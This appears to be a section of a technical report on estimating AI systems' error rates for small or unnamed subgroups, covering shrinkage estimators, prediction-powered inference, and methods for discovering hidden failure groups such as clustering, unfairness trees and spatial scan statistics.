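An evaluator who knows which group each graded case belongs to can estimate a group's error rate as the share of its graded cases that are errors. This is a *direct estimate*, because it uses only that group's cases. With a random sample, the estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when the group is small. If the true error rate is $p$ and the group has $n$ graded cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 6 percentage points with 25 graded cases and 1.5 with 400.

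Groups shrink fast when an evaluator combines several characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 American diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 of the women were over 80, and six of the women over 80 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age band and race made 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators usually leave such small groups out or merge them into a category called "other", and either choice can hide a failure.

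Publishing the direct estimates anyway can lead to wrong conclusions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors who compare every gap with one fixed threshold raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and report the smallest disparity its data could reveal. These tests make the uncertainty clear but don't reduce it. To reduce it without more labels, the evaluator has to use information from other groups.

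### The Fay–Herriot model

In 1979, Fay and Herriot published a method for estimating income per person in places with fewer than 1,000 residents, using the 1970 U.S. census. Their model is still the standard starting point for small-area estimation.

Write $z_i$ for the direct estimate in group $i$ and $\theta_i$ for the group's true error rate. The model assumes that

$$z_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i = m_i + v_i .$$

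Here $m_i$ is a prediction from a regression fitted to all the groups. For a speech recognizer tested in many languages, the prediction might depend on how much training data each language has. The sampling error $e_i$ has variance $d_i$, which falls as the group gets more labels. The term $v_i$ is the group's real deviation from the prediction, and its variance $\sigma^2$ describes how far groups typically are from their predictions.

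The estimate is a weighted average of the two sources of information:

$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\, m_i .$$

Its error is $\gamma_i e_i - (1-\gamma_i) v_i$, so its expected squared error is $\gamma_i^2 d_i + (1-\gamma_i)^2\sigma^2$. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i},$$

the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and the sampling variance. A group with many labels has a small $d_i$ and keeps nearly its own direct estimate. A group with few labels gets something close to the prediction. Pulling the direct estimate toward the prediction in this way is *shrinkage*.

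The evaluator has to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the data. This is often done by averaging the squared differences between the direct estimates and the predictions, then subtracting the amount expected from sampling error alone.

Shrinkage can help even when the prediction is crude. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace the theory to a result that Charles Stein published in the 1950s. With three or more groups and normally distributed data, pulling the separate averages toward any fixed values by the right amount lowers the expected total squared error across the groups, whatever the true averages are. However, the estimates for some groups may get worse.

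*Multilevel regression with poststratification*, which pollsters use to estimate opinion in small states, applies the same idea to individual cases. The evaluator fits a model that predicts the chance of an error from characteristics such as language, age and device, and shrinks the effects of categories with few cases. She then uses the model to predict an error rate for each combination of characteristics, and averages these rates weighted by the actual number of users in each combination. Suppose the model predicts a 10% error rate for Swahili speakers under 40 and 30% for older ones. If 80% of the labeled Swahili cases come from younger speakers, the error rate in the sample will be about 14%. If half of the actual users are over 40, the poststratified estimate is 20%. The method thus also corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people, if the evaluator knows the right mix and has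 recorded the characteristics that matter.

### How 40% becomes 16%

Suppose a group has 25 labels, ten of which are errors, so its direct estimate is 40%. The regression predicts 10%, and groups typically deviate from their predictions by 5 points. The sampling variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 / 25 = 0.0096$ and the model variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The weight on the group's own data is then

$$\gamma = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.0096} = 0.21,$$

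and the estimate is $0.21 \times 40\% + 0.79 \times 10\%$, or about 16%. With 400 labels and the same 40% observed error, the weight rises to 0.81 and the estimate to about 34%.

If chance raised the group's failure rate in its 25 cases, 16% is the better figure. But if the system really fails 40% of the time there, shrinkage makes a serious problem look mild. Under the model, the standard error of the new estimate is $\sqrt{\gamma d}$, or 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 25% and excludes the true rate of 40%.

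This result occurs because the model assumes that groups typically deviate by 5 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, a deviation of 30 points is six times the typical one and practically never happens. But in a localized failure, one group is unlike the rest. If an evaluator estimates $\sigma^2$ mostly from groups where the system works well, the estimate will be small, and the model will treat the failing group's result as noise.

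Shrinking estimates toward the overall mean hides failures most when they are rare. In the earlier example of 100 equal districts, the system errs on 50% of cases in ten districts and 4% in the rest, so the true error rates have a large spread of about 14 points. If a failing district has 25 labels and a direct estimate of 50%, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 36%, which still stands out. If only one district fails, the spread is under 5 points and shrinkage lowers the same estimate to 12%.

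The estimate also depends on how the evaluator measures sampling error. Many analyses estimate it from the group's own results, as in the calculation above. This gives a group with 40% observed error a larger sampling variance than one with 4%, so its high error rate is discounted more heavily. With 25 labels and the same $\sigma^2$, the weight would be 0.21 for the first group and 0.62 for the second. A group with no errors has an estimated sampling variance of zero, so the formula does not shrink a perfect score even if it comes from only ten cases. Herlihy and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating one variance for all the groups and dividing it by each group's number of labels. In the example, a common variance based on a 10% error rate would give an estimate of 22% instead of 16%.

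A simple safeguard is to print the direct estimate and the number of labels next to the shrunken estimate, and to flag groups where the two estimates are far apart. Suppose a group has ten errors in 25 cases. The chance of seeing at least that many would be less than one in 10,000 if the true error rate were 10%, and under 2% even if it were 20%. An evaluator with a hundred groups should expect a few milder surprises, but this result should make her doubt the shrinkage model before she doubts the data. She can then label more cases from that group and analyze the new labels separately. If 40% of a hundred new cases were errors, she could estimate the rate at between about 30% and 50% without relying on the shrinkage model.

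### Why the worst group looks too good

Shrinkage also distorts the spread of error rates across groups. Direct estimates are more spread out than the true error rates because they include sampling noise, while shrunken estimates are less spread out. Malinovsky and Rinott (2009) point out in *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* that the highest direct estimate therefore tends to overstate the highest true value, while the highest shrunken estimate tends to understate it. Both biases grow with the number of groups.

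An example gives an idea of the size. Suppose true error rates average 30% and typically deviate by 5 points, and that each group has about 21 labels, which makes the sampling error 10 points. The weight is then 0.2. With bell-shaped distributions, the highest figures would on average be:

| | Typical deviation from the mean | Highest of 100 groups | Highest of 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rates | 5 points | 43% | 46% |
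| Direct estimates | 11 points | 58% | 66% |
| Shrunken estimates | 2 points | 36% | 37% |
| Shrunken, with the square root of the weight | 5 points | 43% | 46% |

Malinovsky and Rinott recommend the correction in the last row when there are more than about 25 groups. Using $\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead of $\gamma$ shrinks the estimates less and restores the true spread. Louis in 1984 and Ghosh in 1992 had already proposed *constrained* estimates, whose spread matches the estimated spread of the true values. When all groups have the same number of labels, this amounts to the same correction.

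If the model is right, the 36% in the table is correctly the average true error rate of the group that comes out worst in the sample, because that group probably owes its position partly to bad luck. Some group does have a true rate of about 43%, but it may not be the one that came out worst. A company deciding whether to withdraw its product from a particular region needs an estimate for that region, while a regulator who wants to know how bad things get anywhere needs the estimate for the worst region, whichever it is.

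Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, wanted one set of estimates that is reasonably accurate for each group, puts the groups in a good order and has a realistic spread. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes the procedure, in which the analyst estimates the distribution of the true values, estimates each group's rank, and gives each group the value at its rank in that distribution. The result relies heavily on the distribution that the analyst assumed at the start. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, accept that no single estimate can be the best for all three purposes, but argue that one set that does well at each is easier to communicate. Lockwood's free function *triple_goal*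 computes these estimates, the constrained ones and the ordinary shrunken ones, so an evaluator can try all of them with little effort.

For finding failures, it may be more useful to report the probability that a group's error rate exceeds some limit, as Normand and colleagues proposed in 1997 for comparing medical providers. With a limit of 20%, the group with ten errors in 25 cases has an estimated error rate of 16% and about a 20% probability of exceeding the limit. A group with 400 labels and 17% observed error also has an estimate of 16%, but its probability is only about 1%. An evaluator using these probabilities would therefore investigate the first group before the second.

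Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, showed that ranking groups by such probabilities is nearly the best possible way to identify, for example, the worst tenth, if the model is right and there are many groups. Ranking by direct estimates is biased toward putting the groups with the fewest labels at both ends of the list, and ranking by statistical significance is biased toward putting the groups with the most labels there. Lin and colleagues also found that even the best possible ranking can perform poorly in realistic settings, so they advise analysts always to report how reliable their rankings are.

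All of these remedies still depend on the assumption about $\sigma^2$. In the example with 25 labels, using the square root of the weight raises the estimate from 16% to 24%, still far from 40%. The 20% probability also comes from the model under which a 30-point deviation is practically impossible. Constrained estimates adjust the spread to match what the model assumes, so they don't allow for a group that fails badly unless the model does.

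### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

Two papers from 2024 applied these methods to the evaluation of AI systems. Herlihy and colleagues estimated results for groups defined by several characteristics at once. Their *structured regression* describes a group's result as a sum of effects, such as those for being a woman, being over 80 and being Hispanic, plus an extra effect for that exact combination. It can also include other information, such as how ill the patients are. A penalty on the size of the effects keeps small ones at zero unless the data support them. With no penalty the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. The researchers chose the size of the penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

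One test of structured regression used a model that predicts whether a diabetes patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. The test compared estimates from test sets of 5,000 admissions with the results on the full set of nearly 74,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without being less reliable. Two older, simpler shrinkage methods were about equally accurate, so most of the gain in accuracy came from shrinkage itself.

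The analysis detected no differences between groups in the share of returning patients whom the model missed. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small to tell, which is a more careful reading than "no bias found". Only patients who returned count toward this figure, so the usable groups were even smaller than the full groups in the test set.

Their other test used recordings of 105 Black and white speakers, transcribed by five companies' speech recognition systems. Error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. Structured regression moved both estimates toward the average, which made the problem look smaller for Black men, the group with the worst service. The estimates moved further when the researchers counted speakers instead of the 4,282 short recordings, because 105 people are much less evidence. The adjusted figures may be closer to the truth,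 but nobody knows the true rates for these groups.

Adding separate effects is risky when a failure affects only one combination of traits. In the British police test, a model with one effect for sex and one for ethnicity, fitted to the false-match rates of the six groups with equal weight, would estimate a rate of 6.4% for Black women and 3.9% for Black men. The measured rates were 9.9% and 0.4%. The effect for the exact combination is meant to capture such a difference, but in a small sample the penalty may remove most of it.

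In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated language models' accuracy on separate topics within a benchmark. They replaced the simple regression in the Fay–Herriot model with a flexible machine-learning one and combined its predictions with the direct estimates, using the same weight as the Fay–Herriot model. Over many repeated samples from multiple-choice benchmarks, the combination had on average 30% lower squared error than direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone.

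The regression alone was unreliable. Its squared error was 10% lower than that of direct estimation with ten questions per topic, but 52% higher with 50, because the direct estimates improved while the regression's bias remained. The combined estimate had a lower error than direct estimation at both sizes, by 19% and 14%. However, direct estimation was the most accurate on a set of text-generation tasks where most groups were large, with a squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for the combined estimate and 0.0195 for the regression.

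Most of the useful information came from knowing which language model was answering and how confident it was. Descriptions of the topics added little. A model's results in other areas of law may therefore be a poor predictor of its results in an obscure one.

### Using cheap guesses for every case

When human labels are scarce, there are often plenty of cheap substitutes. Another language model can grade every conversation for a few dollars, and for benchmark questions there may be records of how earlier models did. These substitutes contain errors, so *prediction-powered inference* combines them with the human labels and uses those labels to correct for the errors.

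Write $\bar y$ for the average human label among the labeled cases in a group, $\bar f_{\text{lab}}$ for the average guess on those same cases, and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ for the average guess on all of the group's cases. The estimate is

$$\bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{lab}}) .$$

In the basic method, $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose a group has 1,000 conversations and people have graded a random 50 of them. They judged 80% of the 50 successful, while the automatic grader passed 88% of those 50 and 85% of all 1,000. The 50 were apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate drops three points, from 80% to 77%. The automatic grader's leniency cancels out because it affects the 88% and the 85% equally.

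Li and Ignatiadis (2025) explain in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* that the noise in the basic estimate depends mainly on how much the guesses and the labels disagree. The estimate is therefore more precise than a direct estimate when the guesses are good, but less precise when they are bad. Tuning $\lambda$ to the quality of the guesses removes that risk, since useless guesses get a $\lambda$ near zero. But unless the guesses are perfect, a group with 25 labels still has some sampling error, however many unlabeled cases it has. Li and Ignatiadis therefore added shrinkage across groups, which pulls each corrected estimate toward the group's average guess.

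Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine these parts into a complete procedure. They compute the corrected estimate for each group, with $\lambda$ tuned on all the groups together. They then fit a Fay–Herriot model to these estimates, a step they call smoothing, and include each group's average guess in the model's prediction. One version borrows more from closely related groups, so the estimate for one kind of math problem depends more on results from other math problems than on results from logic puzzles. They use the same labels to choose among the candidate methods and to estimate the size of the remaining errors.

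They tested it on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, with Microsoft's phi-4 as the model under evaluation. Because they had phi-4's result on every question, they knew its true accuracy on each type. They repeatedly drew a random tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with the truth. For the guesses they tried the answers of a small model specialized in math, those of a small general model, and each question's historical difficulty, meaning the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. The typical error of the estimates, as a root mean square over the 34 types, was:

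| Method | Math specialist | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Shrinkage toward the common mean | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| The same, after correction with the guesses | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Average guess for each type added to the model | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Borrowing more from related types | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

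With the best guesses, the typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Doubling the number of labels and using direct estimates would have reduced it only slightly more, to 5.6. In squared error, the measure Fogliato and colleagues used, the reduction is 47% with the best guesses, which used historical difficulty, and 23% to 27% with the weaker ones. Fogliato and colleagues reported a 30% reduction on different data, but the comparison suggests that much of the newer method's advantage comes from good guesses.

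Pooling alone, which shrinks every type toward the common mean, cut the typical error by only 2%, probably because the types differ so much that their mean is a poor prediction for any of them. Most of the improvement came from adding each type's average guess to the statistical model. Guesses that are about equally accurate on single questions can differ greatly in how much their averages help. The two small models' answers agreed with phi-4's results about equally well question by question, but the general model's averages helped far more because the specialist was strong in math and weak at following instructions.

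Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. It has 68,371 rated answers from 21 language models in three kinds of conversation, and each combination of model and conversation type is a group, for 63 in total. A tenth of the ratings gave about 108 per group. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano guessed every rating for about six dollars in total. Its guesses correlated modestly with the real ratings for single answers (0.40) but very strongly for group averages (0.93).

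The typical error fell from 2.5 points with direct estimates to 1.5 with the best method. In one sample examined closely, the average width of the 95% intervals shrank from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates. Correcting with the guesses but not smoothing reduced it only to 12. These groups also happened to have the lowest satisfaction, so precision improved where a company would most want it.

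Part of this gain may not carry over to ordinary products. The best method also used facts about each answer, including its length and whether the person had picked it over a competing answer. People gave the answers they picked an average of 82 points and the others 54, so knowing which answer a person picked makes its rating much easier to predict. Most chatbots show one answer at a time, so they don't collect this information. The best version that used only the automatic grader's guesses had a typical error of 1.9 points.

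### Checking the estimates with the same labels

In practice, an evaluator has no complete set of labels to compare her estimates with, so she usually uses cross-validation instead. She divides the labels she has into five parts, fits the method to four, compares its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once.

The trouble is that a direct estimate from a fifth of the labels is very noisy. In the conversation data, direct estimates from the full sample missed by 2.5 points, so those from a fifth of it miss by about 5.6. A method whose real error is 1.5 points will then appear to be off by $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 5.6^2}$, or almost 6 points. Kawano and colleagues worked out how much of the apparent error comes from the noise in the comparison and subtracted it. They compared their corrected score with three alternatives that used the same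 total number of labels:

| Way of checking | True error of the chosen method | Reported error as a multiple of the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Half the labels held back | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels held back | 1.68 | 3.54 |

An evaluator would choose the same method with the correction as with ordinary cross-validation. The correction matters for the reported error, which the evaluator uses to decide whether the estimates are good enough to publish. Ordinary cross-validation would have made the estimates look four times worse than they were, and the evaluator might have paid for labels she didn't need.

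The figure of 1.07 is an average over 100 samples, but a single sample can be further off. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, the score ranked all seven candidate methods correctly but estimated the best method's error at 1.1 points, when its typical error over repeated samples was 1.5. All of this assumes a probability sample, in which every case had a known chance of being labeled.

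### Accurate on average, but for which groups?

These results are also aggregate metrics. The 0.059 in the benchmark test is an average over 34 types of question. If all the error fell on one type, the arithmetic from the start of this report shows that the estimate for that type would be off by $\sqrt{34} \times 0.059$, or 34 percentage points. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average doesn't rule it out. For the conversation data, Kawano and colleagues weighted each group by its traffic, so an error in the smallest group counted about a quarter as much as one in the largest.

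The same goes for the intervals. In the benchmark test, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93% and 95% of the time, averaged over the types. If 33 of the intervals contained it 97% of the time and the remaining one never did, the average would be 94%. Something like this would happen if one type resembled the group with 25 labels and a true error rate of 40%, whose interval would almost never reach 40%. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are designed to have the right coverage on average over groups, whereas intervals for direct estimates are designed to have it for each group. They warn that someone who overlooks this may draw unsupported conclusions about a particular group, and that an evaluator who cares about only some of the groups should not minimize the average error over all of them.

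Smoothing is less likely to hide a real failure when the model's guesses are accurate. If one type of question has historically been very hard, smoothing pulls the estimate for that type toward a low accuracy, which is probably right. The danger is greatest when the guesses are wrong for the same group on which the system fails, as the automatic grader's were for jailbreaks in the safety tests in ten languages. Human labels from such a group would correct the average guess, but if there are only a few, smoothing pulls the estimate back toward what the model predicts from the lenient grader's judgments.

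Researchers could test directly whether these methods reveal a failure confined to one group. The true value for every group is known in both of Kawano and colleagues' datasets, so researchers could report the largest error and the lowest coverage of any group alongside the averages. A better test would be to plant a failure in one group, as Lettich and colleagues did on their artificial maps, and count how often each method finds it. Without such tests, the evidence supports using these methods to describe many groups at once, but gives much weaker support for using them to find the one group where a system fails.

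The risk is highest for groups with no labels. The Fay–Herriot formula still gives them an estimate, but it puts zero weight on their own data and uses only the prediction. Kawano and colleagues say it is an open question when such estimates are reliable. If a table prints them in the same column as the others, a reader may assume the system works in a language that nobody tested.

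## How are failures found in groups nobody has named?

Every method described so far starts from a list of groups. But the cases a system fails on may share a feature that nobody recorded, and then no breakdown by age, hospital or language will separate them from the rest. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this *hidden stratification*.

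A model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the patients whose collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After someone marked which test images showed a drain, the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected how the model did on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model had probably learned to recognize the drain, and it did worst on untreated patients, who are in much more danger.

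Another way to find such a group is to write a fuller list of categories in advance and label the test cases with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that had found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These figures imply that about seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the total.

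Both approaches take a lot of expert time. A list covers only what its author thought of, and someone reviewing mistakes can easily overlook a rare pattern. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search.

### Clustering the cases

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before classifying it. Similar images get similar numbers, so a clustering program can group them without anyone defining the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the collapsed-lung images this way and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a radiologist would probably notice. But the method failed on another set of X-rays, where metal hardware, such as screws, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

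*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If those differences cause errors, the network's embeddings may not separate the affected images from the others.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used embeddings from a different network. It studied a model that detects enlarged hearts, on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. The embeddings came from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and the researchers added the heart model's predicted probability for each image. They formed clusters on a tenth of the images and assigned another tenth, 22,281 test images, to those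 clusters. They then compared each cluster's results with those of all other test images and checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common in it.

This produced 15 groups of between 223 and 4,354 images. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across them, compared with 39% to 60% across 17 groups based on the records. Some of the results:

| Group | Most distinctive characteristics | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
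|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| A10 | pacemakers, positive predictions | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| A0 | men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| A6 | none found | 88% | 22% | 96% |
| All test images | | 87% | 47% | 94% |

The comparison with recorded groups makes the method look better than it is, because the heart model's predictions helped to define the clusters. Group A5 consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive, so its sensitivity has to be close to 100% and its specificity close to zero, whatever the patients are like. The group's accuracy of 61% is the share of its images that show an enlarged heart. Knowing that so many positive predictions are wrong is useful, but an auditor could learn this from the model's overall precision.

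Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They added two marks to the X-rays, a set of vertical lines and a hospital tag, and put them more often on images that showed disease, so that a model trained on these images would rely on the marks. The clustering separated all four combinations of the marks without any information about them. Because the researchers deliberately made the marks very influential, this is good evidence that the method can find large failures but weak evidence about subtle ones.

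Clusters, like zones on a map, depend on the auditor's choices. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical data left the gaps about as large but changed the groups. Four of the new groups were associated with lung diseases, which none of the old ones had been, and the group of men with a high body mass index disappeared.

### Splitting by recorded characteristics

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search combinations of recorded characteristics, so every group they find comes with a description. Their *unfairness tree* is for models that predict a risk, such as a patient's chance of dying within 30 days. For each characteristic, the program sorts the patients, for instance from youngest to oldest, and compares the cumulative share of actual deaths with the cumulative share of predicted deaths at each age. If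 patients under 60 account for 30% of the actual deaths but 20% of the predicted ones, the gap at 60 is 10 points. The test uses the largest gap at any age.

The program shuffles the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to find how large a gap chance alone produces. If a characteristic passes the test, the program divides the patients at the point with the strongest result and repeats the procedure in each part, up to five levels deep. Because the test compares shares, it doesn't detect when a model overstates everyone's risk by the same factor.

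In simulations with 1,000 patients and a model that worked equally well for everyone, the tree raised a false alarm 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When miscalibration was severe, the tree detected it 94% of the time and identified the characteristics responsible 92% of the time. It identified them only 6% of the time when the miscalibration was small.

Neher and Wolfson then applied the tree to six models that predict death after a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. They built the models on a fifth of the patients, searched for groups in three fifths, and checked the findings on the rest. A treatment that saves lives can make an accurate prediction of death look too high, so they compared the predictions with the deaths expected if everyone had received the older of two drugs. For one model, the tree found 5,013 patients outside the United States,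 with a long time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease, who died more often than predicted. It also found 5,993 American patients with less severe signs who died less often than predicted.

The gaps in the held-out fifth of the data correlated strongly with those in the search data, especially after the researchers dropped groups of fewer than 50 patients, so it is unlikely that most of the findings were due to chance. But the groups changed with the metric, and a tree can use only recorded information. For example, it could not have found the patients without chest drains until the radiologist marked the drains.

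### Where the better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden groups by comparing thousands of models instead of studying one. Models that do better on data like their training data usually do better in a new setting too, such as another hospital. The researchers' program, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset where this relationship reverses.

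They first trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and measured each model's accuracy in the original setting. They then ran every model on every example from the new setting and noted whether it was right. OODSelect has to choose a subset of $S$ examples on which the models' accuracies correlate as negatively as possible with their original accuracies. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

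$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{original accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the weighted examples}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Finally, the researchers measured the correlation in models they had not used in the selection.

For chest X-rays, the correlation across all 71,433 images from the new hospital was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

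| Data from the new setting | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

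A model can do slightly worse on three quarters of the images and still have higher overall accuracy if it does much better on the remaining quarter. For example, if one model gets 78% of the larger subset and 87% of the remaining images right, while another gets 79% and 75%, their overall accuracies are about 80% and 78%.

Ghassemi's remark, quoted by Jarvis, that the best model could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data appears to refer to these shares. The remark is too strong, because a correlation of −0.3 means that models with higher original accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, not that the best model does worst.

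Difficult images alone don't explain the result. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, and in random subsets it stayed strongly positive. The reversal also held, though less strongly, when they checked it on models with a different architecture from those used to select the images. But they used the same images for both steps, so this check doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other patients.

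Some of the subsets are easy for a person to describe. The one from the wildlife cameras contained many infrared pictures and half-hidden animals, whereas most of the training pictures showed animals in daylight. The chest X-ray subset is harder to describe. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, so knowing that a patient belongs to that category would tell a doctor little about whether the patient is in the subset. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the subsets, and found the answers unreliable.

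### Scanning a map

When cases have locations, an auditor can test whole regions. Epidemiologists use the *spatial scan statistic* to look for clusters of disease, and it works equally well for clusters of errors. The auditor supplies a set of candidate regions, such as squares of many sizes. Suppose there are $N$ cases with $K$ errors in total, and a region $R$ contains $n$ of the cases and $k$ of the errors. Write $p = K/N$ for the overall error rate, $p_{\text{in}} = k/n$ for the rate inside the region, and $p_{\text{out}} = (K-k)/(N-n)$ for the rate outside. The likelihood ratio

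$$\Lambda(R) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{in}})^{n-k}\; p_{\text{out}}^{\,K-k}(1-p_{\text{out}})^{(N-n)-(K-k)}}{p^{K}(1-p)^{N-K}}$$

measures how much better two separate rates explain the data than a single rate does.

In a set of 1,000 cases with 100 errors, a region with 15 errors in 50 cases has a likelihood ratio of about 4,000. A region with three errors in five cases has twice the error rate, but its ratio is only about 44 because such a result is much more likely to occur by chance.

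The auditor finds the largest ratio on the map and tests whether chance could explain it. She keeps every case where it is, assigns the errors at random with the same probability everywhere, and records the largest ratio on the resulting map. She does this 999 times. If the real value ranks fifth among the 1,000, chance alone produces a value that large about 0.5% of the time. The comparison already allows for the number of regions she searched, because she takes the largest ratio from each random map too.

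Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, applied this to a model that predicts whether a reported crime in Los Angeles is serious. The model correctly classified 58% of the 61,266 serious crimes in their test data. They divided the city into a 20-by-20 grid and found five cells that differed from the rest by more than chance would explain. In one of these cells, in Hollywood, the model correctly classified only 51% of almost 3,000 serious crimes.

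They also compared the scan with the score by Xie and colleagues, which averages over many random maps. On artificial data where every case had the same chance of a good outcome, that score was 0.0522. On data where one half of the map had twice as many good outcomes as the other, it was 0.0431, wrongly rating the second set as fairer. The scan classified both correctly. In real mortgage data, the averaged score was most sensitive to cells with five or fewer applications, all refused, while the scan identified cells with many applications.

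With enough data, a scan flags many regions. Sacharidis and colleagues divided 206,418 mortgage decisions among 2,000 overlapping squares and found that 700 squares had approval rates significantly different from the rest of the country. An auditor therefore also has to consider how large each difference is. The results also depend on which regions are tested. Lettich and colleagues point out that Sacharidis and colleagues did not measure how often the method finds a failure whose location is already known.

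Lettich and colleagues extended the scan to sets of places that people regularly visit. In their example, a lender approves 40% of the people who visit a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block every week, compared with 60% of everyone else. These people may live in different areas, so a scan of home addresses could miss the group.

### Fair to each group but not to combinations

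Even when every relevant characteristic is on record, the number of combinations can make a failure hard to find. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
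| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate reports by race and by sex would show no difference. The same could happen with error rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalized results for single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations of them.

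Two attributes are easy to cross, but the number of groups grows quickly with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, overlapping groups, because a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the group with the worst fairness violation is as hard as a general learning problem for which nobody expects an algorithm that is always fast. The connection to learning also suggests a practical method, which is to train a second model to predict, from the attributes alone, where the first model's false alarms fall. If the second model succeeds, the people it flags are a group with a high false-alarm rate.

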